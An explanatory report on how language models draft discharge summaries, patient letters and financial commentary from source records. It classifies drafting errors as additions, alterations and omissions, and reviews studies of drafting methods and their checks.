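# AI drafting of discharge summaries, patient letters and financial reports from records: errors, checks and sign-off

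## The documents, the records and what faithful means

Hospitals and companies keep detailed records and often have to turn them into prose for others. A hospital doctor writes up a patient's stay for the family doctor, and a finance department explains the year's accounts to shareholders. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft these texts for a professional to read, correct and sign. Most people who later rely on the text never look at the underlying record, so it is important that the checks before signing catch anything the model invented or left out.

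### Writers and readers

A discharge summary describes a hospital stay for whoever looks after the patient next. In public hospitals, junior doctors usually write it, and interns do so from their first day, often with no formal teaching in the task, according to *Enhancing hospital discharge summary writing skills*. In the UK, the *Transfer of Care* standard covers summaries sent to general practitioners (GPs), care homes and community services. The Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB) drew up the standard, and NHS England has owned it since January 2026. Under the standard, the hospital's electronic record is expected to supply much of the content, such as diagnoses, medicines and test results. The person completing the summary adds the plan, the requests for action and a short clinical account of the stay, which researchers call the hospital course. The specimen that accompanies the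 standard, *Hospital discharge combined scenario and example discharge*, bears the name of a "Dr A Junior", in the first year after medical school, and includes a request for the GP to monitor the patient's blood pressure.

A discharge summary is largely a list of tasks for the GP. *General practice follow-up after hospital discharge in older adults* (Klepacz, Long and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 263 patients aged 65 or over at seven English practices. Of their discharge summaries, 160 contained requests for the practice, 551 in total. Of these requests, 384 concerned medicines: 266 to start a new repeat prescription, 76 to stop a drug and 42 to change a dose. Another 58 were for tests. The practices left 50 requests undone without a recorded reason, and eight of these lapses harmed seven patients, five of whom went back into hospital. This harm occurred even though the summaries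 included the requests. If a summary omits a request, the practice may never learn that it needed to act.

Doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* wanted a brief to-do list at the top of the summary because they might not have time to read a long document. Doctors in *Designing a tool ensuring older patients the right medication* wanted to know the reason for any change of medicine, which a medication list alone does not give.

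A patient letter covers the same stay in plain language. The patient or a relative uses it to take the right tablets, keep appointments and recognise warning signs. Clinicians write these letters themselves or, increasingly, edit a draft that a model has made from the discharge summary.

Finance staff usually draft the commentary in a financial report, and senior officers or directors approve it. The commentary explains changes in the figures, such as a fall in profit, and points out risks that the main figures do not reveal. Investors use it to decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and lenders use it to judge whether their money is safe.

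### From written rules to language models

Computers wrote text from data long before language models existed. In *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology*, Pauws, Gatt and colleagues (2018) describe the classic design as a sequence of five separate steps: interpret the data, select what to report, put it in order, choose the words, and produce grammatical sentences.

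Their main medical example is BT-45, which summarised 45 minutes of monitor readings and treatments for babies in neonatal intensive care. In a three-minute sample, a nurse or doctor gave morphine at 10:39, the baby's heart rate and blood oxygen then dipped, blood pressure rose, and two temperature readings stayed level. BT-45 scored each event's importance using rules collected from clinical experts. The score could depend on context, so a slow heart rate might count for more after morphine. The steady temperatures scored too low, so BT-45 left them out. The finished text was 23 words long and included "There was a momentary bradycardia and mean BM rose to 40" (a slow heartbeat, and a rise in blood pressure). When researchers tested BT-45 away from the ward, its summaries supported decisions about as well as the usual charts, but less well than summaries by human experts, who took hours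 to write each one.

The Associated Press built something similar for company earnings. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* (2015) describes how the business editor Philana Patterson and her colleagues had to turn loose news judgement into rules for a program called Wordsmith. They set exact ranges for what counted as a large or small gap between earnings and analysts' forecasts, and these ranges determined the wording and whether a missed forecast went in the headline. The system produced about 3,500 stories a quarter, most of which went out without an editor's review.

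In July 2015 Netflix split its stock, giving shareholders seven shares for each one they held, but the data feed did not reflect the split. Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the story generated by the program Wordsmith, in which Netflix shares had "decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". The investment had actually more than doubled in value. The program had applied its rules correctly to bad data. A text can therefore match its record and still be false, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

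A language model writes a document one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without such rules. Software assembles the record as text, including notes, laboratory results and medication lists, and places it in the model's input with an instruction, such as to write the hospital course for a GP. The model uses everything in the input to compute a probability for each possible next token, the software selects one, and the cycle repeats until the document is complete. The probabilities depend on both the record and patterns in the model's training text. A phrase that is common in discharge summaries can therefore appear in a draft even though nothing in this patient's record supports it.

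Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, point out that language models merge the formerly separate steps of selecting, planning and wording. A developer who wondered why BT-45 had left out a temperature could look up the rule, but with a language model there is normally no list of selected facts to inspect before the prose appears. The prose can also be false even when every figure in it comes from the record. When Eida and colleagues had models write general statements about small tables, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, used only the tables' variables and values, yet fewer than half of its statements were true. Larger models did much better, but they too can state a false relation between correct numbers.

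Hospitals already use such tools. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists Epic's chart summaries, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero, and describes clinical notes as the main input to such systems. In this report, the source record is everything the model receives to write from, including tables, coded fields and free-text notes. Structured data is information in fixed fields, such as laboratory values, prescriptions or the lines of an income statement. Much of the clinical research concerns free text, and its results may not apply to drafting from structured data alone.

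### Two invented cases

A 74-year-old patient spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, starts at 98 µmol/L, rises to 164 and falls to 121. On day 2 the doctors stop ramipril, a blood pressure drug that can make a kidney injury worse, and plan to reconsider it after a blood test in one week. A radiologist notices a 9 mm nodule in the lung and advises a repeat CT scan in three months. Nobody has recorded whether the patient ever smoked.

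A company's revenue rises from 400m to 420m while its operating profit falls from 48m to 42m. Its operating margin, which is operating profit divided by revenue, falls from 12% to 10%. A note to the accounts discloses that a lender has waived a loan covenant, a condition the borrower must meet. Covenants often limit debt relative to profit, and a breach can allow the lender to demand early repayment. A waiver means the lender agrees not to enforce the condition, often for a limited time.

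A model drafts a discharge summary from the hospital record and a commentary from the accounts. Both drafts read well, and they contain these errors:

| Source record | Draft | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ramipril stopped on day 2, to be reconsidered after a blood test in one week | Ramipril continued | Alteration |
| Nothing about smoking | Patient never smoked | Addition |
| 9 mm lung nodule, repeat CT advised in three months | No mention | Omission |
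| Margin down from 12% to 10% | Margin fell "by 2%" | Alteration |
| Loan covenant waived | No mention | Omission |

### Additions, alterations and omissions

A draft is faithful when the source record supports everything in it and it includes everything its reader needs from that record. It can fall short in three ways. An addition is a statement that the record does not support. An alteration is a fact from the record that is wrong in the draft, such as a changed dose, date or sign. An omission is a fact in the record that the reader needs but that is missing from the draft.

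Some additions are more substantial than a line about smoking. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, looked at three commercial AI scribes, tools that write a clinical note from a consultation. Two of them added physical examinations to the notes of telephone consultations.

Many studies use the word hallucination, but with different meanings. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something new. These correspond roughly to alterations and additions. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study of notes made from consultation transcripts, counts fabrications, wrong negations and wrong causes as hallucinations, so its total includes some alterations.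 The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has separate categories for factual errors and hallucinations. Two studies could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same drafts, even if both counted correctly.

The definition of an addition is harder to apply to patient letters. In *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 rewrote discharge letters for patients, and about 24% of the sentences contained medical information that the model had supplied itself. These are all strictly additions, but a sentence explaining what pneumonia is may be exactly what the patient needs, and a reviewer can check it against a textbook. A sentence about the patient's own history has to come from the record.

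Omissions raise the opposite problem, because a summary should leave out most of its source. The temperatures missing from BT-45's text, for example, were not an error. Whether an absence counts as an omission depends on the fact's salience, meaning how much it belongs in the document. Lin and colleagues studied 5,000 hospital stays, whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. They used a language model to compare each sentence with the hospital course that a clinician had written, and it labelled 63.5% of the sentences as unrelated. A check for omissions therefore has to pick out the missing nodule from hundreds of sentences that were rightly left out.

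### Why an omission is harder to see

A reviewer checking the patient's draft line by line would find that the medication chart contradicts the line on ramipril. A search for the line on smoking would find nothing in the record. That result is weaker because, as *CuraView* (2026) notes of invented facts, no entry refutes them and a checker can only flag the lack of support, but the reviewer still has a sentence to question. The draft doesn't mention the nodule at all. To discover that it is missing, the reviewer must start from the record, decide which facts the GP needs, and look for each of them in the draft. Lin and colleagues similarly note that there is no fixed set of claims to verify. A reference summary, written by a professional for the same case, would provide such a set, but in daily use it does not exist because the model is drafting that document.

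Automated checks have this problem too. An LLM judge is a language model used to find errors in another model's text. Two figures describe how well any such check performs: recall (the share of real errors it finds) and false alarm rate (the share of error-free items it flags). Fox and colleagues found that ordinary LLM judges were good at telling a correct note from one with an addition or alteration, but were close to guessing when the flaw was an omission. Their explanation is that an omission "leaves no text to point at".

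Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) suggest a possible cause inside the model in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models an original document and a copy with lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Language models relate parts of a text through a mechanism called attention, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When the researchers put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Their original results are out of date, since a rerun in *Croissant Tasks* (2026) scored above 90 out of 100 after splitting the documents into chunks and adding quality checks. That progress helps less with discharge summaries, because a model checking one has to judge whether a missing line should have been included, whereas in AbsenceBench every missing line is an error.

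People may share this weakness, but the evidence is mixed. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) describes a long line of psychological research in which people notice what is present more readily than what is absent, unless they have a clear idea of what ought to be there. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to identify. But in an experiment with AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the other planted errors. Perhaps the physicians already knew what such a message should contain. They may also have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which would let wrong sentences through as easily as omissions.

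### The gravest error and the most visible one

Asgari and colleagues class an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The ramipril line meets this definition. A GP who believes the patient never stopped the drug has no reason to wait for the blood test before prescribing more, and the kidneys have not fully recovered, so the error could cause harm within days. There are also several chances to catch it, because it conflicts with the medication chart, the bag of tablets the patient took home, and what the ward told the patient about them.

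The "never smoked" line matters more when the patient has a lung nodule, because smoking raises the risk that a nodule is cancer, and a doctor who reads the line may worry less. A patient who did smoke would spot the error at once in a copy of the summary.

Most small nodules are harmless, but some are early cancers, and the repeat scan is meant to tell them apart while treatment is still likely to work. If the summary omits the nodule, the GP does not chase the scan, and the patient, who may never have heard of it, does not ask. This is the least visible of the three errors in this patient's case, because nothing in the document looks odd, and quite possibly the worst. It may come to light only when symptoms appear, long after the three months have passed.

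The visible error in the company's draft is "by 2%". The margin fell by two percentage points, which is about a sixth of its former level. A 2% fall would leave it at 11.76%, and on revenue of 420m that means a profit of 49.4m, a rise on the previous year. Anyone with the income statement can correct this mistake in a minute, but nobody could spot the missing waiver from the revenue and profit lines. An investor who reads only the commentary learns that margins are under pressure, but not that the company has needed its lender's forbearance. Accountants call an error or omission material when it could change a reasonable user's decision, and omitting the waiver could easily meet that test. The investor can still find the waiver in a note to the published accounts, a protection the GP may not have.

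## Deciding what the document must contain and whether the record holds it

To judge a draft discharge summary, a reviewer has to know what belongs in it. Regulations and professional standards partly define this by listing points a summary should cover. A language model can cover those points faithfully only if the source record contains the facts, and much of what doctors write at discharge may not appear in the notes.

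### What the rules ask for

The US federal regulation on hospital medical records, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, requires a discharge summary with the outcome of the stay, the patient's destination and the provisions for follow-up care. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which issued the rule, gives more detail in its manual for hospital inspectors. In an older part of the manual, *A-0467* (2013), follow-up provisions include appointments, plans for care by other services, and how the patient's needs will be met after the stay. Inspectors also check for a final diagnosis.

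CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) gives a longer list of the medical information a hospital sends to whoever treats the patient next. The list is a guide to what may be necessary, and CMS does not present it as complete. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits US hospitals, moved its discharge summary requirement closer to the federal rule in January 2026, as it explained in *Accreditation 360* (2025). Its surveyors recorded 138 findings about incomplete discharge summaries between May 2024 and May 2025, making this the fourth most common problem with hospital records, according to the slides for the same briefing, *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025).

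The UK standard divides a summary into 22 sections. Six are mandatory, ten are "required", meaning the hospital should include them if it has the information, and six are a local choice. An official notice set 31 October 2022 as the deadline for full compliance with the PRSB standard. PRSB's *eDischarge Summary Standard* (2019) describes take-up as slow.

The table compares the two lists and adds a judgement about how far fixed fields could supply each part.

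| Content | CMS list | UK standard | Can fixed fields supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | Principal diagnosis | Mandatory | Mostly, but a code rarely shows how sure the doctor was |
| Allergies | Included | Mandatory | Yes |
| Medicines | Full list, showing changes made in hospital | Optional | Names and doses, but often no reason for a change |
| Test results | Tests still pending, and how the results will arrive | Optional | Values, but not what the doctor made of them |
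| Account of the stay | Brief description | Mandatory | No |
| Follow-up | Booked appointments, referrals, care instructions | Required if available | Bookings, but not the thinking behind a plan |

In UK discharge summaries, medicines are formally optional, even though they accounted for most of the requests to GPs that Klepacz and colleagues counted. The clinical summary, which is the account of the stay, is mandatory and must be free text. The NHS's *Overview of the eDischarge headings*, which covers the technical format for sending summaries, lists two coded profiles (templates for structured entries) each for diagnoses and allergies, but none for the clinical summary.

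For the patient with pneumonia, fixed fields could supply the diagnosis, the three creatinine results and the date ramipril was stopped. They would probably not show that the doctors stopped ramipril because of the patient's kidneys and planned to reconsider after a blood test. The nodule is likely to appear only in the text of the radiologist's report. The hospital may have a field for smoking, but a blank field doesn't mean that the patient never smoked.

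A summary can also have something under every heading and still leave out the nodule. The CMS list mentions pending results and booked appointments, but neither applies here because the first scan's result is already in and nobody has booked the repeat scan. The repeat scan belongs under follow-up care, but software that only checks whether that section is empty would accept a summary that lists just the blood test there.

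### How much of a doctor's summary is in the notes

CMS allows a covering doctor to write the summary if that doctor knows the patient's condition, care and discharge plans. The writer may therefore know things that are not in the chart. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much of a summary depends on such knowledge.

The researchers took 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical care records. Two models, the general Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B, each wrote a discharge summary for every stay. They were given only free-text notes from doctors, nurses, radiologists and others, without the structured laboratory results or medication orders. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, split the doctors' summaries and the drafts into single facts. It checked whether the notes fully supported each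 fact and whether the other summary of the same stay also contained it. The researchers call this method FairSumEval.

The doctors' summaries contained 33,522 facts, and the method found support in the notes for only 6,301 (18.8%). It found support for 65.4% of the 10,417 facts in Llama's summaries and 63.5% of the 11,900 in Med42's. Even a model that correctly reproduced every supported fact in the doctors' summaries would have matched less than a fifth of the facts the doctors wrote.

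The answers to the two questions give a map of where each draft and the doctor's summary agree and differ:

| Fact | Llama: supported | Llama: no support found | Med42: supported | Med42: no support found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the doctor's summary and matched by the draft | 2,091 | 516 | 2,700 | 650 |
| In the doctor's summary, missing from the draft | 4,210 | 26,705 | 3,601 | 26,571 |
| In the draft and matched by the doctor's summary | 3,240 | 946 | 2,731 | 635 |
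| In the draft, missing from the doctor's summary | 3,574 | 2,657 | 4,829 | 3,705 |

The first and third rows differ because the method splits each document into facts separately, so one long fact in one summary may match two short ones in the other.

Dua and colleagues call everything in the second row an omission and everything in the fourth an addition, which is broader than the definitions used so far. The missing nodule would be in the second row under "supported", because the radiologist's report contains it. Llama left out 67% of the supported facts in the doctors' summaries and Med42 left out 57%, although both models had been given these facts. A follow-up plan that the doctor never wrote down before discharge would also be in the second row, but under "no support found", and no model could be blamed for missing it. "Never smoked" would be in the fourth row under "no support found".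 A correct detail from the notes that the doctor chose to leave out would be in the fourth row under "supported", and it might be useful or just clutter.

The researchers summarise the map by dividing the number of shared facts by the number of distinct facts across both documents. For Llama's supported facts, the average of the two match counts is 2,665.5. The two documents contain 6,301 and 6,814 supported facts, so the overlap is 2,665.5 / (6,301 + 6,814 − 2,665.5), or about 0.26. Llama's published scores, which are averaged over stays, are 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for the rest. Med42 scored 0.236 and 0.026. Across stays, scores on the two kinds of fact were only weakly correlated (0.22 and 0.17).

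Older automatic scores don't clearly separate facts the notes support from facts they don't. ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order, had a correlation of 0.49 with Llama's overlap with the doctor's summary on unsupported facts, and only 0.10 with its overlap on supported ones. The doctor's summary is a flawed standard for judging drafts because it includes facts missing from the notes, and a developer who chooses a model by its ROUGE-L score may favor drafts that repeat those facts.

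### What "no identified support" means

Dua and colleagues note that the 81.2% of doctors' facts without identified support are not necessarily errors. A doctor may have learned a fact from the patient, inferred it from several notes, or recorded a decision made that morning. The hospital may also have recorded the fact somewhere the models had no access to. For instance, discharge summaries often list laboratory values and medicines, and the study excluded the structured versions of both. It also left out five types of note, including pharmacy and social work, though these occurred in only 12 of the 200 stays. The figure therefore overstates how much would be missing from a hospital's full record.

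The test was also strict, counting a whole fact as unsupported if the notes lacked any of its details. This makes the models' results hard to interpret as well. About 35% of Llama's facts and 36% of Med42's had no identified support. The models had only the notes to work from, so some of these facts must be additions or alterations, but others may be reasonable inferences that failed the test. The study does not separate them, so neither percentage is a hallucination rate.

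The automated judgements seem fairly reliable. Five clinicians, each reviewing a different stay, agreed with 19 of 20 decisions about support. Claude Opus 4.6, which assessed 797 decisions without seeing the original labels, agreed with 88%. It disagreed with 14% of the "no support" labels, which are so common that even a modest error rate would change the headline figure. If Claude was right every time, and its disagreements were spread evenly across doctors' and models' facts, about 28% of the doctors' facts would be supported instead of 18.8%, which is still a small minority.

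Llama-3.3 and Med42-v2 are older open models, well behind the best systems of late 2026. The researchers got similar results with Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, which are not current either. A stronger model would probably leave out fewer of the facts that the record supports. It could not recover a decision missing from its input, though it might produce a more convincing guess.

### When nobody has recorded the decision

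Some doctors put the fullest account of a discharge in the summary itself. LSU's *Discharge Records*, part of an older legal text, describes the temptation to write very little in the chart on the day and save the details for the dictated summary. It calls this habit less than ideal but accepts it if the doctor dictates the summary at once. The habit works much less well when a model writes the first draft, because no one has yet written down the decision.

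Suppose the ward team agreed on the last morning that the hospital would book the repeat CT scan for the nodule, but nobody wrote this down. The model has the radiologist's advice but no record of who will act on it.

A doctor can supply the missing decision before the model starts drafting by typing or dictating a line such as "hospital to book CT". This takes a little time, but the UK standard requires the doctor to add the plan anyway. The line also becomes part of the source record, so a later check can compare the draft with it.

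Alternatively, the draft can mark the gap: "Repeat CT advised in three months. Who will request it is not recorded." The signing doctor can then fill it in, and if the doctor misses it, the GP can at least see that the matter is open. But the software has to detect that something is missing. It can easily detect an empty plan section, but to detect that a plan lacks a responsible person, it has to check for something more specific, such as who will arrange each test that a report recommends. A draft with too many marked gaps would also save the doctor little work.

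The model might instead guess. If it wrote "outpatient CT arranged", a common phrase, when nobody had booked a scan, the GP would have no reason to chase it. This false reassurance could do more harm than leaving out the arrangements. In the FairSumEval results, 26% of Llama's unsupported facts and 15% of Med42's matched something in the doctor's summary. Comparison with that summary can't prove a fact true or false, but these figures give little reason to trust a guessed follow-up plan.

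The company's accounts have a similar gap. The income statement shows that the operating margin fell, but not why. If the finance department hasn't recorded a reason, a model asked to explain the fall can only offer a plausible one, such as higher wages or energy costs. Someone who knows the business has to supply the reason.

### Facts lost before drafting begins

Even a carefully recorded fact may not reach the model. Epic's chart summary tool for outpatient doctors accepts at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah (2026). It selects recent notes automatically unless the doctor picks them. The tool helps doctors prepare for appointments and does not draft discharge summaries, but the same limit in a drafting tool would often be too small for the record of a hospital stay. The records that Lin and colleagues studied averaged about 580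 sentences per stay, so 24,000 characters would allow about 41 characters, or roughly seven words, per sentence.

Dua and colleagues faced a similar limit, because Med42 could handle only 8,192 tokens. The instructions and space for the answer left about 5,650 for notes. The full notes fitted for 114 stays. For the other 86, the researchers kept the earliest notes that fitted, which could leave out the day of discharge. The missing notes do not explain why so few of the doctors' facts were supported, because the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 stays with full notes. Current models can take in much more text, so whether a product has a limit this small now depends largely on how the company builds it.

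For the patient with pneumonia, the facts lost would depend on which notes the tool selects first. A tool that selects recent notes first would keep the improvement in creatinine to 121 but might drop the day 2 decision about ramipril, and also the nodule if the scan was done on admission. A tool that selects the earliest notes first would keep the nodule but might lose the final plan. In either case, the draft could agree with everything the model received, so a reviewer could find the omission only by checking the hospital's full record. It would help if the tool listed the notes it had not used.

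### Errors already in the record

Doctors often start a progress note by copying the previous day's and updating what has changed. Suppose the day 1 note contains "continue ramipril" and the doctors stop the drug on day 2. If nobody deletes the old line, it may reappear on days 3, 4 and 5. The model then receives four statements that the patient takes ramipril and one that the patient does not. It has to identify the day 2 entry as a decision and the later ones as leftover text.

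Removing duplicates does not necessarily solve this. Dua and colleagues removed near-duplicate notes before giving the rest to the models, a sensible way to save space in a study. But a copied note with one changed line is a near-duplicate, and that line may be the most important one in it. If software kept the day 1 note and discarded a day 2 note that differed only in the words "stop ramipril", it would delete the decision and keep the outdated instruction.

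Medication lists go out of date in much the same way. The list a hospital receives on admission shows what the patient took at home, including ramipril. CMS expects the discharge list to be reconciled, meaning that staff have compared it with the treatment given in hospital and identified the changes. If the model receives only the admission list, "ramipril continued" is an accurate copy of a wrong source, like the Netflix story. Checking the day 2 orders would catch the error, provided someone had entered the stop order.

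Missing units and dates can make correct numbers misleading. The patient's creatinine results of 98, 164 and 121 µmol/L show a kidney injury that has partly recovered. Without dates, a model could put them in the wrong order. The order 98, 121, 164 would suggest that the kidneys were still getting worse, and 164, 121, 98 would suggest a full recovery. American laboratories usually report creatinine in mg/dL, so 121 µmol/L would appear as about 1.4. If that result arrived from another hospital without its unit, it could look like an extraordinary fall from 164.

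The phrase "blood test in one week" needs a date as well. If a doctor wrote it on day 2 and the patient goes home on day 5, the test is due on day 9. A draft that repeats the phrase in a summary dated day 5 moves the test to day 12, although every word comes from the record.

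## Producing the draft

Software could prevent this last error by working out the date, day 9, before a language model writes anything. Developers can choose how much of the task to give to code and whether to give the model the record all at once or in pieces. These choices affect which errors reach the person who signs.

### Templates filled from fields

The oldest method is the template, which needs no language model. A developer writes a fixed text with gaps, and software fills each gap from a field in the record. For the patient with pneumonia, "Latest creatinine: [result] µmol/L" becomes "Latest creatinine: 121 µmol/L". A template will never invent a smoking history, and a tester can check every gap in advance. But it copies whatever the field contains, so an out-of-date medication list would still produce "ramipril continued". Every summary would also omit unexpected scan findings,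 such as this patient's nodule, unless the developer had provided a gap for them.

Hospitals can combine a template with a language model. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MORPHEUS in a neonatal intensive care unit in India. GPT-4o mini writes each section separately from structured data and notes, while code inserts identifiers, body measurements, dates and vital-sign ranges. If a section stays empty, the template prints "Not documented during admission". This statement can be false because the system cuts the source text for many sections to the latest 8,000 characters to save time and money. Vital signs and nursing notes reached that limit in at least half of the stays, so an event early in a long stay could be in the record and still appear as undocumented.

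### One prompt for the whole record

The simplest way to use a language model is to put the whole record into one prompt with instructions for the summary. The model can then connect facts from different days, such as a rise in creatinine and the decision to stop ramipril.

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how doctors and data scientists developed a GPT-4 prompt for discharge summaries at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The doctors chose 52 admissions of patients they had treated. The team used 43 to develop the prompt and kept nine for a final test. GPT-4 received only free-text notes and wrote two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with its requests for action.

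The team first watched doctors write summaries to see which documents they used. After the first round of drafts, it removed nursing notes and other documents the doctors found less useful, and added four good examples to the prompt. It also removed any existing discharge summaries, so some first-round drafts may have been based on records that already included the finished summary. When a record was too long, the software split it into five overlapping parts and asked GPT-4 to delete repetition from each, which could remove the only line that had changed in a copied note. The team also had to adjust a content filter that was blocking some prompts as violent.

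The doctors then said whether they would sign each draft:

| Would you sign it? | Round 1 (43 drafts) | Round 2 (39 drafts) | Final test (9 drafts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 (53%) | 21 (54%) | 3 (33%) |
| Yes, with minor changes | Not offered | 11 (28%) | 5 (56%) |
| No | 20 (47%) | 7 (18%) | 1 (11%) |

Refusals fell sharply between the first two rounds, but the share of drafts that doctors would sign unchanged stayed almost the same. The new middle answer option may explain much of the apparent improvement. There were also only nine test cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from 2% to 43%. Only one doctor judged each draft.

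GPT-4 had more difficulty writing the plan than describing the hospital stay. Doctors rarely record when they have completed a task, so GPT-4 had to infer what still needed doing, and it was often wrong. It also had difficulty when specialist teams had written conflicting plans. In three of the nine test cases, the notes were insufficient and the reviewing doctor would have had to ask the treating team.

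A model that drafts from a single prompt can also confuse old events with new ones. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, GPT-4o attributed events from a patient's past to the current visit, so the researchers added examples to the prompt.

Stricter instructions help with some errors more than others. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three models write patient summaries from the same 500 partly artificial menstrual-health records, which were mostly structured data. Rules about evidence and uncertainty reduced the share of unsupported claims from 24.2% to 18.8%. The share of important fields missing from the summaries fell only from 22.0% to 20.5%, and the text became about two US school grades harder to read. No clinician has validated these automatic scores, and the omission score counts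 some paraphrased facts as missing. The models were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

When a record doesn't fit in one prompt, the software can split it. Stanford's ChatEHR does this and processes the parts in parallel. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its summaries contain an average of 0.73 hallucinations (information not in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record). These figures exclude omissions because the method looks for unsupported claims.

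Software can also search the record and give the model only the relevant passages. The evidence on this is mixed. In *ClinTraceBench (2026)*, models answered questions about patients more accurately with the full record than with retrieved passages or a condensed summary. Retrieving ten passages instead of three raised the chance of finding the right one from 85% to 98%, but did not consistently make answers more accurate. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records (2026)* found that one search method performed about as well as a long input, at much lower cost. Both studies tested retrieval of specific information, and neither compared finished discharge summaries. Software can search for the answer to a question such as "Why did the doctors stop ramipril?", but it may miss a lung nodule that nobody knew to ask about.

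### Drafting in stages

MedAgentBrief, developed at Stanford, has the model build up the summary over several steps. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe the process:

1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note, which gives the patient's history and examination, and the final progress note.
2. It works through the remaining progress notes in date order. For each one, it picks out important information, adds it to the draft and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
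3. It reviews the draft for unsupported claims and tries to correct them.
4. Software turns the tags into links to the full notes.

Because the model processes each note separately, it is less likely to overlook the day 2 decision about ramipril. But because of the order, the first draft may already contain the final creatinine result, 121, when the model reaches the earlier note with 164. It then has to add the older result without presenting it as the latest. The model may also drop a fact at each revision. *VeriFact (2025)* used a similar method, and its prompt included an instruction to refine the draft with new information but none to keep what was already there. If only the radiologist's report mentions the nodule, a model that works through just the progress notes will miss it.

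Grolleau and colleagues compared this staged process with a single prompt on the same 30 Stanford patients, using free-text notes. Senior doctors read each patient's original discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary must include. A vote among ten language models then determined whether each draft contained them, and the results agreed closely with the judgments of seven doctors. With GPT-4o, the single prompt captured 48% of the 90 facts and the staged process captured 65%. The staged process also did better with every other model in the study, but it cost more and took longer.

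The staged GPT-4o drafts still missed about a third of the key facts. Some of those facts may never have been in the notes, since the doctors chose them from finished summaries. Only five of the 90 facts were follow-up actions, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a draft would include the repeat CT scan. It also doesn't show which steps helped. When Stanford doctors later tried MedAgentBrief on a ward, they reported omissions more often than any other error, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

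Singh and colleagues also compared a single prompt with their staged system, MORPHEUS, on the same patients. After writing the sections, MORPHEUS checks for missing ones and tries to fill them from related parts of the record. It found 2,799 gaps across 401 babies and filled 1,087. Some of the others were correctly left empty, such as the death note for a baby who went home. The staged versions had fewer omissions than the single prompt. The most complete version was the one just before final assembly, so tidying the text may have removed some facts.

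These results should be read with caution because GPT-4o mini graded summaries it had written. The paper also reports conflicting scores for unsupported statements. Its abstract gives the system a better score than the doctors (0.95 against 0.78), but its discussion gives the system a worse one (0.692 against 0.738).

Other staged systems shorten the record before drafting. *AgenticSum* (2026) selects sentences from the record, drafts from them and then corrects weakly supported passages. If the selection step omits a finding, such as a nodule, the draft will have no passage about it to correct. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, note that such systems handle long records more easily, but can select the wrong sentences and leave the model to make sense of disconnected ones.

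*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that first extracts facts into a fixed list. GPT-4o then writes from the list, gives the type and date of each source note, and highlights conflicts between notes. This would help with the conflicting notes about ramipril, but it would help with the nodule only if the list had a place for unexpected findings.

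### Choosing sentences with a graph

*Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds summaries entirely from sentences copied from the notes. To learn which ones to copy, it uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns the meaning of a sentence into a graph of points for concepts and lines for the relations between them. "The doctors stopped ramipril" becomes a point for stopping, with one line to the doctors, who do it, and another to ramipril, which they stop. Software can use such graphs to match sentences with similar meanings but different wording.

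The method has six steps:

1. Software turns every sentence in a past patient's notes into a graph and joins these graphs together. It does the same with the discharge summary a doctor wrote for that patient.
2. It links points in the two large graphs that have similar meanings.
3. It treats the links as pipes and calculates how much could flow from the notes to the summary. Closely related passages carry more, and the software removes links that carry little.
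4. It pairs sentences in the notes with the summary sentences that receive most of their flow. Each paired sentence gets the label of the matching section, such as "hospital course". The rest get the label "no section".
5. A small neural network learns from these labels.
6. For a new patient, the network assigns each sentence in the notes to a section or discards it. Software copies the chosen sentences into the summary.

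The graphs therefore provide the training examples, and the trained network can work without a doctor's summary.

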